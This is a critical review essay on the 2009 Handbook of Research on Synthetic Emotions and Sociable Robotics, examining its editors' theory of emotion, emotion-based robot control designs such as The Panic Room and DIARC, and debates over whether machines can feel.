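# The Handbook of Research on Synthetic Emotions and Sociable Robotics (2009), edited by Jordi Vallverdú and David Casacuberta

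## What the editors meant by synthetic emotions

The *Handbook of Research on Synthetic Emotions and Sociable Robotics* (IGI Global, 2009) is a 598-page collection of 24 chapters about building emotion into computers and robots. Its editors, Jordi Vallverdú and David Casacuberta, are philosophers of science at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. Vallverdú teaches the philosophy and history of science and computing. Casacuberta studies the cognitive and social effects of new media, and in 2000 he published a book in Spanish on what an emotion is.

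The book belonged to two young fields, affective computing and sociable robotics. Affective computing is the effort to make computers recognise, express, model or use emotion. It took its name from a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of MIT. Sociable robots interact with people or other robots through social signals. Research on them owed much to Kismet, a robot head with movable ears, eyes, lips and eyebrows that Cynthia Breazeal developed at MIT from the late 1990s.

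### The argument of the preface

Vallverdú and Casacuberta begin by writing that "thirty years ago" emotion research was close to a desert island. In their account, neuroscientists saw the frontal lobes mostly as a source of trouble, and lobotomies were common. Cognitive psychologists regarded emotion as a cause of irrationality, and anyone in AI who took an interest in it probably wanted a trick for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

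The editors give three reasons why this changed. First, neuroscientists showed that emotion takes part in human decisions. The editors cite Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman whose character changed after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe in 1848. Second, psychologists built more detailed cognitive models of emotion and collected evidence for them, which gave other researchers something to work with. Third, affective computing proved useful in communication between people and computers, while builders of simple autonomous creatures were adding emotional elements to their prototypes. The editors conclude that emotion belongs in the design of intelligent machines.

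That conclusion needs a further premise, because the evidence from brain injury concerns how humans decide, and a machine might rank its options differently. The editors came closer to supplying that premise a year later in *Emociones sintéticas* (Casacuberta and Vallverdú, 2010), where they argue that intelligence requires motivation and motivation requires emotion. They rely on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal lobe. One patient, an office clerk, would start a letter, leave it after two minutes to tidy the filing cabinet, make a call, then pick up a report and drop it before the end of the first page. He could still reason but could no longer tell what mattered most.

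The case supports the claim that a decision-maker needs something that marks some options as more worth pursuing than others. It is less clear that this has to be an emotion. The editors mention Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and nobody thinks it cared about winning. They would answer that Deep Blue is not intelligent in the broad sense. That is fair, but it limits the argument to machines that must balance many goals at once.

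The claim about practical value was also weaker than the preface suggests, as two of the book's contributors had already pointed out. In *HCI and the Face*, Bartneck and Lyons (2007) report on a workshop they ran in 2006 on the use of faces in human-computer interaction. The participants, whom they describe as experts, listed applications such as language tutors, health advisers and robot companions for the elderly. None had become a lasting commercial success, and Sony discontinued its robot dog Aibo in 2006.

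Vallverdú and Casacuberta expect this programme to give engineers applications that are better at communicating with people and at doing their tasks. They also expect it to let neuroscientists and psychologists test their models "in silicon", that is, by running them on a machine. They hope for new models of how emotion and cognition relate, and for a fresh view of the old philosophical problems of whether qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of pain) are real and how physical processes relate to conscious experience.

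### Thirty years ago

Counting back from 2009, the desert island dates to about 1979, which is too late for lobotomy. Staudt, Herring and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, place the decline in the 1950s, when doctors turned against the operation and began treating severe psychosis with chlorpromazine. López-Valdés, Arellano-Mata and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*, date it to roughly 1960 to 1980, but they too describe an almost complete halt by the end of that period. Some psychiatric brain surgery continued. *The incidence of psychosurgery in the United States, 1971–1973* surveyed 1,901 American neurosurgeons, and the 1,481 replies accounted for 1,039 psychiatric operations over three years, or about 350 a year, compared with tens of thousands of lobotomies over the middle decades of the century.

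The real history would have supported the editors' argument fairly well. Staudt and colleagues note that many lobotomy patients became apathetic, emotionally blunted and disinhibited, and López-Valdés and colleagues add difficulties with planning and organising. The editors credit later neuroscience with connecting dulled emotion and poor planning. The operations destroyed too much tissue to show that one caused the other, but they gave doctors a hint of the connection decades before Damasio's work.

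In their 2010 article, the editors draw on earlier research by the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose cross-cultural work on faces appeared in 1973. In their account, Ekman told islanders with no ties to Western culture a story about a hunter who meets an angry wild pig, never using the word "fear", and asked them to make the hunter's face. Most could then pick out the matching expression in photographs of Americans, and Americans could do the same with photographs of the islanders. The article also mentions Parry, Kenneth Colby's 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient well enough to convince some specialists.

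In AI, the paper hardest to reconcile with the preface is *Why robots will have emotions*, by Sloman and Croucher (1981). They argued that emotions arise from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates a motive, or triggers a new one, it can disturb the processes that other motives have started. On this view, understanding emotion requires studying the architecture of a whole mind. Sloman and Croucher presented the paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the field's main meeting, and did not have the Turing test in mind. Ten years later, in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) traced this line of thought back to a 1967 article by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI.

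In 2010, Casacuberta and Vallverdú put the historical claim more carefully, saying that cognitive scientists did not study emotion rigorously until well into the 1970s and that the developers of classical AI showed little interest in it. This version is much easier to defend, because a few papers do not amount to a research field. The handbook's preface also jokes about three psychology textbooks with three different lists of emotions, one of which counts hunger as an emotion while another calls it a drive. That kind of disagreement was not yet over, since by the editors' own later account psychologists were still arguing in 2010 about which emotions are basic.

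### An emotion reorders goals

The editors set out their theory of emotion most fully in the 2010 article, which draws on Casacuberta's earlier book. They describe emotions as central psychological processes that readjust a person's goals and plans according to that person's values. They suppose that every living thing has a hierarchy of goals, each with its own plans. Survival and reproduction are at the top, physical safety or a good job is some way below, and things like washing the car at the weekend are near the bottom. The highest goals mostly go unnoticed because nothing in ordinary life threatens them.

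Their main example is a pedestrian who is crossing the street to buy the new Arcade Fire record when a distracted driver runs a red light and heads straight for him. His fear makes him revise his hierarchy of goals, so that survival, dormant until then, replaces buying the record at the top. His body responds automatically with adrenaline and extra blood and oxygen, and he jumps clear.

The editors separate this from two neighbouring cases. Shutting one's eyes against a bright light is a reflex. Ordering an orange because the doctor has forbidden chocolate and cream is an ordinary decision, reached by reasoning from conscious beliefs and desires. An emotion lies somewhere between, and they set two conditions for it:

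- Part of the response must be automatic and universal. Ducking and making a frightened face belong to fear; phoning the police afterwards does not, even though fear prompted the call.
- A feeling, strong or faint, must accompany the response and affect what the person decides. If two people run from the same danger, one in panic and the other quite unmoved, only the first is afraid (unless the second is a superb actor).

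Simon had made a similar proposal in 1967, when he treated emotion as an interruption that lets an urgent need displace whatever a system is doing. The editors' proposal also closely resembles that of Sloman and Croucher, whose paper they cite. The editors mainly add an insistence on feeling.

Fear of an oncoming car is the easiest case for the theory. It is harder to say which goal moves up or down when somebody grieves or enjoys a piece of music. The editors give emotion a second role that accounts for some of these harder cases. Someone deciding how to get to the theatre remembers spending twenty minutes looking for a parking space, and the memory brings back the stress. The thought of the metro brings back boredom, and the thought of the play brings back pleasure. The person uses these feelings to weigh the options and takes the metro. The theory therefore contains two mechanisms, an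 alarm that interrupts and overturns the current plan and a set of remembered feelings that helps to form one, and an engineer could build either without the other.

### Top-down and bottom-up

The editors sort attempts to build synthetic emotions into machines by the two traditions of AI. Top-down designers build intelligence from symbols and rules, and regard the physical details as secondary. Bottom-up designers, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks as the leading figure, start with simple systems that sense and act, and expect complex behaviour to emerge when these are combined.

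Casacuberta and Vallverdú place Cyc, Douglas Lenat's database of common-sense knowledge, in the top-down group. It holds some 100,000 concepts and a million statements. Lenat found that Cyc had to include what emotions mean in the situations where they occur, but he did not think Cyc itself had emotions. The editors put Kismet in the same group, as a machine that imitates emotional expression. The fit is awkward because Breazeal came to Kismet after working on Cog, a robot from Brooks's own programme. The editors say plainly that Kismet simulates emotions rather than having them. They still think the simulation is valuable, because people are more comfortable with such a machine than with a cold and efficient one.

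The editors favor the bottom-up approach, in which the designer begins with pain, pleasure, attraction and aversion as working parts of the machine. Their model is an insect, such as a fly that dodges a swatter. The fly reacts to an alarm signal until the danger has gone, and this is enough for a fly. Richer emotions would develop later, as the machine's interactions with its surroundings and with other machines became more complicated.

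At the end of the article the editors go further and call for artificial environments that actually have pain or pleasure. They argue that simulation is not enough, borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a computer that simulates a storm does not get wet. They conclude that simulated emotion, however useful in products, adds very little to theory. This is hard to reconcile with the preface, which presented testing psychological models "in silicon" as one of the main attractions. Meteorologists have learned a great deal about storms from computer simulations. The storm comparison is a strong objection only if the aim is to make a machine that is afraid. A simulation may be enough to find out whether a theory of fear predicts how frightened people behave.

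### Synthetic emotions and protoemotions

The glossary to the editors' chapter, *Modelling Hardwired Synthetic Emotions* (2009), formally defines a synthetic emotion as a state of an artificial system that shares all the core properties of biological emotions and has an equivalent effect on the system's behaviour. A protoemotion has only some of those properties, and Vallverdú and Casacuberta think it is worth studying as a step towards full synthetic emotions. In their simulation, The Panic Room, the protoemotions are pain and pleasure.

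The glossary requires all the core properties but does not list them. Candidates from the 2010 article are a change in the order of goals, an automatic response and a feeling. If feeling is required, no machine in the book is known to qualify, and by the editors' own judgment Kismet does not. The article gives some support for leaving feeling out, since the editors say there that whether a computer feels anything is irrelevant for practical purposes. Even then, a robot would need an alarm that reorders its goals across all its activities, with effects equivalent to those of fear in an animal. A program that labels the mood of a song falls far short of this standard, which it was not designed to meet.

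Hardly any of the machines in the handbook have synthetic emotions by the strict definition. Most have protoemotions at best, and some only detect emotion in people. In 2008 the editors had used a much looser definition, calling synthetic emotions a built-in, self-regulating system that reacts to whatever inputs it can collect. That definition is too broad rather than too narrow, since a thermostat would satisfy it. The contributors' work falls somewhere between the two definitions, and it is more useful to ask what job emotion does in each chapter than whether the emotion is genuine.

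### The six parts of the book

The opening chapter shows how these jobs can overlap in one machine. In *Emotional modeling in an interactive robotic head*, Déniz Suárez, Lorenzo and colleagues (2009) describe CASIMIRO, a prototype social robot they built from several software modules, whose emotional model helps regulate its behaviour. In the abstract, they cite examples of interactions with users that "suggest" the model is suitable, which is modest evidence. In an earlier paper on such a head, *Expressive Robotic Face for Interaction*, Déniz, Antón and colleagues explained that social robots break down so easily because people use their social abilities mostly without awareness, so engineers do not know what form a solution should take.

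Christoph Bartneck and Michael Lyons wrote the third chapter, on facial expression, whose argument they first developed in their 2007 paper. They observe that researchers usually tested their programs on neatly cropped footage of heads, filmed under controlled conditions and showing a few standard expressions labelled by human experts. They recommend working on easier problems that give useful results sooner. For example, a system that can tell a smile from a frown is already useful, even if it confuses anger with disgust.

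Vallverdú and Casacuberta arranged the chapters in six parts, but the same job can appear in more than one part. For instance, the physicist Claudius Gros proposes a control mechanism in the philosophical part. The table lists authors as they appear in the editors' preface.

| Part | Chapters and authors | Job of emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing emotions | 1 CASIMIRO: Déniz Suárez and colleagues; 2 music: Laurier and Herrera; 3 faces: Bartneck and Lyons | Recognised in users and in music; expressed by robots |
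| Emotional social robots | 4 robot teams: Banik and colleagues; 5 choice of goals and tasks: Scheutz and Schermerhorn; 6 navigation: Lee-Johnson and Carnegie | Used for control |
| Philosophical questions | 7 motivation: Gros; 8 whether robots can feel: MacLennan; 9 gender: García-Ordaz and colleagues; 10 moral emotions: Gomila | Used for control in 7; otherwise a philosophical subject |
| Modelling emotions | 11 economics: Cipresso and colleagues; 12 commitments: Aubé; 13 appraisal: Rodríguez and colleagues; 14 anger and fear: Raïevsky and Michaud; 15 surprise: Macedo and colleagues; 16 language: Adi | Modelled as theory; also a signal for agents in 14 |
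| Applied artificial emotions | 17 Turing test: Shah; 18 virtual creatures: Ramos and colleagues; 19 physics teaching: Psycharis; 20 memory and personality: Francis and colleagues; 21 learning environments: Gorga | Recognised and expressed in dealings with users; used for control in 18 and 20 |
| Ambient emotion | 22 ambient media: Lugmayr and colleagues; 23 The Panic Room: Vallverdú and Casacuberta; 24 invisible AI: Crutzen and Hein | Recognised in users in 22; used for control in 23 |

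## Emotion as a way to control behaviour

A machine can use emotion without showing it. In the four designs below, an event changes an internal quantity that the designers call an emotion, and that quantity then changes what the machine does. All four are open to the objection that engineers already call such a quantity an adaptive parameter, and it is not obvious that calling it an emotion adds anything.

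### The Panic Room and its successors

The simplest design is the editors' own, a Python program called The Panic Room that they presented in 2008. It simulates ambient intelligence, in which the sensors and responses belong to a room rather than to a single machine. The program labels each sensor signal as positive or negative. The label changes how the program processes later signals and can set off a preset response to danger. Such a room might label a sudden rise in temperature as negative, give extra weight to the next readings and sound an alarm.

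The Panic Room sorts its input into good and bad and responds automatically, as a smoke detector does. It differs only in that a negative signal affects how it treats later signals, so any claim that it has protoemotions depends on this feature. The 2008 version had fear instead of pain as one of its two protoemotions. Vallverdú and Casacuberta later placed fear, along with anger and sadness, among the emotions built on pain and pleasure. They justify this simple design by citing Stephen Wolfram's observation that very simple programs can produce great complexity.

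Their handbook chapter describes a second version, TPR 2.0, which they wrote in Processing, a language designed for visual work. They gave it a clearer display and a database that records and recalls paths through the simulation, whether chosen by people or generated by the program. They also added a small memory, as a first step from fixed reactions towards learning from experience. In the abstract and introduction they call the first version's results "interesting" and successful, but they give no measurements there and don't show that a room with protoemotions detects danger sooner, or raises fewer false alarms, than a room with an ordinary threshold.

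The word "hardwired" in the chapter's title is also a problem. In the glossary, Vallverdú and Casacuberta define a hard-wired response as one that is part of the system's physical structure and not simulated by software. The Panic Room is a software simulation, so by their own definition its responses are not hard-wired. They probably use the word in its common sense of fixed rather than learned, but then its memory makes version 2.0 less hard-wired than its predecessor. In their 2010 article, Casacuberta and Vallverdú cite both versions as promising examples of simulation.

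The editors followed TPR 2.0 with The Game of Emotions, a simulation designed to find out how complex emotions could emerge from protoemotions. It used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the more successful members of a population. The Panic Room could not test this central promise of the bottom-up approach because it had only two labels and fixed responses. The editors later applied some of their ideas about emotions and moods to robots that interact with people.

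### Boredom and stress in Gros's network

Gros (2009), in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, asks how a machine that nobody directs could decide what to do, which he calls the motivational problem. He argues that reasoning cannot solve it, because reasoning finds the means to a goal that something else must supply. In his view, most AI research had avoided the problem by leaving the choice of goals to people. A robot footballer may carry out elaborate calculations about the ball and the other players, but it plays until the match ends or its battery fails, because it cannot break off out of anger or curiosity.

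Some of a system's goals come from its need to survive. Gros defines survival variables as quantities that must stay within a set range for the system to keep functioning, such as an animal's blood sugar or a robot's battery charge. The system is rewarded for actions that bring a variable closer to its target and penalised for actions that move it further away. These reinforcement signals make it more or less likely to repeat an action. But they give no direction to a robot with a full battery in a safe room. Gros thinks that emotion then guides behaviour, favouring activities such as exploration, whose benefits may appear only over a lifetime.

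He models the mechanism on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread through brain tissue and change how readily large groups of neurons respond. The equivalent in a machine is a broadcast signal that adjusts thresholds or learning rates across a whole network. Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, gives a formula for the output of a single model neuron:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(βr − θ))

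Here r is the neuron's total input, θ is its threshold, and β is its gain, which determines how sharply the output rises with the input. An ordinary signal from another neuron adds to r, while a modulatory signal changes β or θ. With invented values of r = 2, β = 1 and θ = 1, the output is about 0.73. If a broadcast modulatory signal raises θ to 3, the same input produces an output of about 0.27.

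The formula only partly supports Gros's sharp distinction between ordinary and modulatory signals. In this example, raising the threshold by 2 has the same effect as adding an ordinary inhibitory input of −2. The distinction holds better for the gain, which multiplies the input, and for learning rates.

Gros separates neutral from emotional control because the body and brain regulate a great deal without emotion, so broadcasting alone does not make a signal emotional. Neutral control acts whenever its conditions arise, however often that happens. Emotional control has a preferred level of activity, and the system receives a penalty when the actual level is too high or too low. Gros calls the whole arrangement diffusive emotional control.

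His example of boredom and stress comes from a network that stays active without outside input. Groups of neurons become dominant one after another, each suppressing its competitors for a while. The network therefore needs a way to detect whether sensory input is affecting this activity. Each site compares its input from the senses with its input from the rest of the network, and signals a control unit if the sensory input did more to activate it. When the control unit's activation passes a threshold, it broadcasts a learning signal that changes the links between the senses and the network.

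Suppose the control unit's preferred rate is 10 learning signals a minute, and the penalty is one tenth of the distance between the actual rate and the preferred one. The numbers and the penalty rule are invented for illustration.

| Place | Learning signals per minute | Penalty | Gros's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 2 | 0.8 | Bored |
| Office with a few people | 11 | 0.1 | None |
| Crowded station | 25 | 1.5 | Stressed |

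A system that tries all three places will come to prefer the office, even if its battery is equally full in each. With a neutral control unit, the network would still learn from its input in all three places, but this mechanism would not make it prefer any of them. The preferred level lets a regulator of learning also produce goals. Someone still has to choose the figure of 10, a role Gros gives to genes in animals, but the machine doesn't have to be told to look for an office.

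The evidence for this is thin. Gros and a colleague, Kaczor, modelled only the neutral form of the control unit. Gros explains that emotional control would be meaningless in such a small network and says that a more complete system could have boredom and stress. He also admits that there was no direct clinical evidence for his main hypothesis, which links reward to the activity level of emotional control. He supports it with the everyday observation that angry people usually try to become less angry and are content when they succeed. He keeps the hypothesis because it specifies precisely what programmers should build.

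Gros also makes the much larger claim that advanced cognitive systems without diffusive emotional control are unlikely to exist. His main reason is that evolution produced this kind of control and no alternative was known. This suggests that such control works, but it is weak evidence that nothing else would.

### Whether to ask again

In *Affective Goal and Task Selection for Social Robots*, Matthias Scheutz and Paul Schermerhorn use emotion more modestly, to help a robot decide whether an action is worth trying. They describe DIARC (distributed integrated affect cognition and reflection architecture), a control system for robots that work with people. Each component produces an evaluation signal, a quick score of how good the current state is for its purposes. The robot can use these scores when it lacks the time or knowledge to calculate the expected value of every option.

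Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *The Utility of Affect in the Selection of Actions and Goals*, a companion paper from 2009, give the arithmetic. The robot keeps two numbers between 0 and 1, one for positive affect (P) and one for negative affect (N). Both start at 0. After each success, P rises by a fixed fraction of the distance it has left to 1, and N rises in the same way after each failure. Both gradually decay back to 0. To judge an action with benefit b and cost c, the robot calculates:

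a = 1 + P² − N²

u = a × b − c

It makes the attempt if u is positive. In their example, a lost robot considers asking somebody for directions, with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 5 per attempt. The table shows a run of failures, each closing a quarter of the remaining distance, and omits decay for simplicity.

| Failures so far | N | a | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 88.8 |
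| 2 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 5.9 |
| 13 | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.3 |

The robot stops after the thirteenth failure. With the slow decay that Schermerhorn and Scheutz include, it continues for about nineteen attempts.

The same rule lets the robot switch between options. Suppose that it also has a more ambitious option with a benefit of 150 and a cost of 15. It starts with that option, which has a net value of 135, compared with 95 for the other. Repeated failures lower a, and once a falls below 0.2, the less ambitious option is better. In their calculation, the robot switches by the tenth attempt.

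Schermerhorn and Scheutz call the quantity *a* an "affective estimate" of the likelihood of success. It starts at 1, as if success were certain, but can rise to almost 2 after a run of successes, so it is not a probability. If the robot knows the probability of success, they use that in place of the 1 in the formula.

They argue that the affective rule improves on standard decision theory because it determines when the robot should stop. If the chance of success is always 0.5, each attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45, however many have failed. They also try a model in which every failure is evidence of some lasting obstacle, such as a noisy room. The estimated chance of success then falls from 0.5 to 0.24 and 0.18 before it settles at about 0.17. Another attempt still has a positive expected value in both models, so a robot following standard decision theory would never give up.

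On these numbers, however, the robot should not give up, because even at 0.17 another attempt is worth about 12 more than it costs. Schermerhorn and Scheutz call a setting reasonable if the robot stops at about the point where its total costs overtake the benefit. But stopping does not recover the costs of earlier attempts, so they are no reason to stop. The affective rule is easier to defend when the robot does not know the probabilities and the room really is too noisy. Robots are often in that situation, and it is the one Schermerhorn and Scheutz mainly have in mind.

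The rule can also make a robot more willing to ask after each failure. If failures raise N at only five times the rate of decay, the two effects balance when N is 5/6, or about 0.83. When a robot starts above that level, N decays by more than each failure adds. Schermerhorn and Scheutz report this effect in their curves and conclude that the size of the increase must be chosen carefully. They suggest that a robot could learn it separately for each action.

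Two years later, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz acknowledged another weakness. The robot's mood combines results from unrelated activities, so failures in other activities can make the robot too pessimistic about asking for directions. He compared this with the way a funny joke improves a person's overall mood, and called the mechanism a "better-than-nothing stand-in" for accurate records.

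The curves in the companion paper come from the formulas, not from trials with a robot. Schermerhorn and Scheutz add that the architecture had worked in experiments with people, citing a 2006 study. In it, Scheutz, Schermerhorn and Kramer found that a human-robot team performed better when the robot expressed affect and responded to the person's affect. This is evidence that emotional communication helps a team, but it does not show that P and N help a robot choose its actions.

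### Emotions that steer a robot

In *Robotic Emotions*, Lee-Johnson and Carnegie apply emotion to robot navigation, a task with no social side. They say they want mechanisms with practical utility rather than aesthetic appeal. Some of the robot's emotions come from built-in interpretations of nearby events, and others from associations it has learned and stored on a map.

In their glossary, Lee-Johnson and Carnegie distinguish global emotions from mapped emotions. A global emotion has a single intensity that depends on what the robot perceives now, while a mapped emotion has intensities attached to particular places because of earlier events there. Emotions change the settings of the robot's planning and control systems and bias its choice of route. After nearly hitting something in a doorway, the robot might slow down immediately and later take a longer route to avoid that doorway. Lee-Johnson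 and Carnegie also separate survival drives, which adjust settings that affect the risk of events such as collisions, from strategic drives, which change how the robot plans without directly affecting its safety.

The fullest account of the controller is Lee-Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Emotion-based Parameter Modulation for a Mobile Robot Planning and Control System* (2021), which dates from 2008 but was published online later. The controller has three layers, which deal with position, direction and velocity. The direction and velocity layers compare possible movements by multiplying their weighted scores, where some earlier systems added them. Multiplying keeps the total low if the score for either speed or safety is near zero, whereas in a sum a high score for speed can make up for a poor one for safety. Lee-Johnson says that this may make the robot more flexible without making it less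 safe, but also somewhat less efficient. The loss of efficiency comes from the scoring method, so a robot without emotions that used the same method would have it too.

Lee-Johnson tested the emotions in extensive simulations with automatically generated environments. This is a better test than a single hand-built course, which a designer might unconsciously suit to the robot. *Mobile Robot Navigation Modulated by Artificial Emotions* (Lee-Johnson and Carnegie, 2010) reports quantitative results showing situations in which each emotion can improve performance, but its abstract does not give the size of the gains. A benefit in some situations also does not show that the robot does better overall, since caution that prevents collisions in a cluttered room could waste time in an empty one.

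*A Model of Artificial Emotions for Behavior-Modulation* (2018) makes a more direct comparison, testing robots that move in groups under three conditions: without emotions, with emotions that modulate behaviour, and with emotions plus shared information. The robots coordinated their movements better with emotions, and the designers did not have to tune the parameters for the task. The result supports this general approach, although it concerns a different system.

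### Emotion or adaptive parameter

One could remove the word "emotion" from all four designs without changing how any of them works. The Panic Room would then have a danger flag, Gros's network a target rate, DIARC a running score and the navigating robot a set of adjustable weights. Lee-Johnson comes close to conceding this by describing the method as parameter modulation in the title.

Gros made a similar criticism of other people's work in 2010. He wrote that most models of synthetic emotion treat emotions as state variables that interact with other such variables, and that these emotions could just as well count as ordinary cognitive processing. He reserved the term "true synthetic emotions" for diffusive control. DIARC's P and N do not meet that standard, because they enter the calculation like any other quantity. The navigating robot comes closer, because its emotions change the settings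 of other processes. But Gros's test depends on a particular theory of how emotion works in the brain, and he had no direct clinical evidence for the part of that theory that separates emotional from neutral control.

Scheutz, by contrast, does not think that affect has a strict definition, so he defines each state by its function within a particular architecture. Fear, for instance, can be a controller that tracks how often signs of danger occur and makes the machine avoid them more strongly as its output rises. On this view, fear in a machine is a parameter, and it counts as fear because of what raises it and what it does. Scheutz sets aside the separate question of whether the machine feels anything. His definition would exclude a setting that is merely labelled "fear", and other researchers can check whether a machine meets it.

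He also asks why anyone should use a poorly defined affective mechanism when a known, perhaps optimal, algorithm already solves the problem. He proposes building affective and non-affective machines for the same task and comparing their performance relative to their cost. In an invented example, a planner that scores 95 at a cost of 50 gets 1.9 points per unit of cost, while an affective controller that scores 80 at a cost of 10 gets 8. The comparison also needs a minimum standard of performance, because a machine that scores 5 at a cost of 0.1 would get 50 points per unit of cost but perform too poorly to be useful.

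Scheutz's own results from simulated creatures are mixed. States resembling hunger, thirst and fear tended to evolve, but states resembling anger did not. Simple forms of planning did not improve overall performance, particularly once he accounted for the resources that processing required. In contests over food, however, the most successful agents were those he calls rational, which kept a tally of past wins and losses to decide who should get the food. More of them survived than of the agents with mood-like dispositions such as general anxiety. He adds that most of these studies used only a rough overall measure of the resources required.

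The tally in those contests looks very much like DIARC's P and N, since both summarise past success and failure in simple numbers. Scheutz calls one rational and the other affective, which suggests that the label matters less than how the robot compares with its rivals. The obvious rival for DIARC would be a robot that counts successes and failures separately for each action. It would need only two numbers per action, and failing to open a door would not make it less likely to ask for directions.

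## Feeling, morality and the designer's assumptions

Whether the control designs work does not depend on whether the machine feels anything. Other chapters discuss whether a robot could feel its emotions, whether emotions would make it a moral agent, and what its designers assume about the people who will live with it.

### Acting afraid and feeling fear

A robot that detects a threat, drops its other tasks and retreats acts afraid. In *Robots React, but Can They Feel?*, MacLennan asks whether it could also feel fear. He accepts that synthetic fear can do for a robot much of what fear does for an animal, reorganising its thinking and behaviour so that it protects itself. His question is a version of what the philosopher David Chalmers called the Hard Problem of how physical processes relate to conscious experience. The problem is hard because it seems possible to imagine a "zombie", a being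 whose brain and behaviour are normal but who experiences nothing. If such a being is possible, a robot's behaviour cannot prove that it feels.

MacLennan breaks experience into its smallest units, which he calls protophenomena. He explained the reasoning at length in *Consciousness*, two years before the handbook appeared. Physicists explain heat by setting aside the feeling of warmth and reducing temperature to the motion of molecules. MacLennan thinks it is a mistake to try to reduce the feeling itself to something an outside observer could measure. But researchers can reduce an experience to smaller experiences and match these with small parts of the brain. In vision, a protophenomenon might be a tiny patch of colour at one point in the visual field, rather like a pixel. Moods and feelings have protophenomena too. The intensity of each protophenomenon corresponds to activity at some physical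 site, perhaps a neuron, and a person's conscious state might contain 10 to 100 billion protophenomena.

People do not normally notice a single protophenomenon. MacLennan compares them to air molecules, which people notice only when enough of them move together as wind. His argument about robots has four premises:

1. A conscious emotion consists of many protophenomena acting together.
2. Protophenomena depend on certain physical properties of their sites in the brain.
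3. Anything else with those properties would have protophenomena too, just as substances other than water are liquid if their molecules attract one another in the right way.
4. Nobody yet knows what the properties are, but research on human consciousness could find out.

He concludes that whether a robot could feel is an open empirical question. The 2007 article goes through several possible answers.

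| Where protophenomena might arise | What this would mean for a robot |
|---|---|
| Electrical activity in the body of a neuron | An artificial part might do, if it reproduced the same electrochemical processes and the cell did not have to be biological |
| The flow of chemicals between neurons | The robot's parts would need whatever property makes the relevant chemicals special |
| The opening of a cell's membrane to its surroundings | The robot might need living cells |
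| The brain's electromagnetic field | The robot's parts might have to interact with their own field in a similar way |
| Any physical system that carries information | The robot's parts would have protophenomena, and with the right organisation it would almost inevitably be conscious |

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. Living cells, electrochemistry and information processing all occur together in a human brain, so it is hard to tell which of them matters for experience. If surgeons replaced some neurons with artificial parts that did exactly the same work, the patient would report no change, even if some of the experience had gone. MacLennan acknowledges that assuming people's accounts of their consciousness to be true begs the question. He relies on observers trained to examine their own experience, but they too have to report what they find. In *Ethical Treatment of Robots and the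 Hard Problem of Robot Emotions* (MacLennan, 2014), he was still outlining an approach to the question.

MacLennan is more definite that a robot would need a rich representation of its body and of the physical state of its internal processes to have conscious emotions. He adds that this representation is important even for a robot that feels nothing. The requirement is plausible for emotions such as fear and anger, which people feel partly in the gut. Some of the handbook's own machines would not meet it. The Panic Room monitors a room, and DIARC's two affect scores summarise successes and failures, not the condition of a body.

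### Pain in a simulation

Casacuberta and Vallverdú say that whether a machine feels anything is "totally irrelevant" to its practical uses, but that anyone who wants a machine that feels must first solve the problems of consciousness and qualia.

Later work on emotional expression gives some support to the practical half of this position. In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter imagine a robot programmed to frown and then attack the nearest target. Anyone who sees the frown should back away, whether or not the robot is really angry. A real emotion isn't always a reason to comply, either. A child who throws a tantrum because there are no sweets for dinner is truly angry, but the parents should still serve dinner. Díaz and Blatter conclude that people should look at what accompanies an expression, such as a tendency to attack. But feelings can also accompany an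 expression, so the editors' "totally irrelevant" is too strong for a companion robot whose owner wonders whether ignoring its sad face would be cruel.

The editors base their call for real pain or pleasure in machines on a comparison with a simulated storm, which leaves nothing wet. They assume without argument that pain is like a storm in this respect. Yet some simulations do the very thing they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and one that simulates a chess player really plays chess. If pain is like wetness, it depends on what the machine is made of, and no simulation will produce it. But pain may be more like addition and depend on how the machine is organised, in which case a good enough simulation would be in pain. MacLennan treats this as an open question.

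The Panic Room fails to produce real pain on either view. A program cannot have pain merely by simulating it if pain is like a storm. It could if pain is like addition, but the Panic Room sorts signals into good and bad and keeps a small memory, which is very little of the organisation that goes with pain in an animal. The editors more or less concede this, but they do not specify what would turn simulated pain into real pain.

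Success would also create a moral problem, because if the pain were real, every run of a pain experiment would hurt something. The editors want an emotional environment partly because researchers could control it and observe it easily. The 2010 article discusses privacy and the disgust people may feel when machines record their emotions, but not the interests of a machine in pain. MacLennan points out in his 2007 article that rights often rest on the capacity to suffer, and that people once defended vivisection by calling animals "just machines". Sharkey (2025) cites a view, reported by Robert Sparrow, that machines cannot be proper objects of concern unless they can suffer. By that standard, the editors propose to create a proper object of concern and then experiment on it. Researchers could begin with pleasure alone, but the editors model the simplest emotion as an alarm.

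### Emotion without feeling

In the editors' theory, a feeling accompanies every emotion. This is the first premise of what Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls the naive argument: emotions require the capacity to feel, machines cannot feel, and so machines cannot have emotions. Vaidya rejects the premise in the case of anger, which he thinks is essentially a judgement. He draws on how people regulate their emotions; for example, someone who has calmed down completely may still be angry about an insult. He concludes that a machine with general intelligence could be angry but not in a rage, because rage requires a feeling.

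This suggests the answer may differ between emotions. The editors describe two people running from danger, of whom only the panicked one is afraid. The example is convincing for fear, but it would be less convincing for anger, and less still for something like regret.

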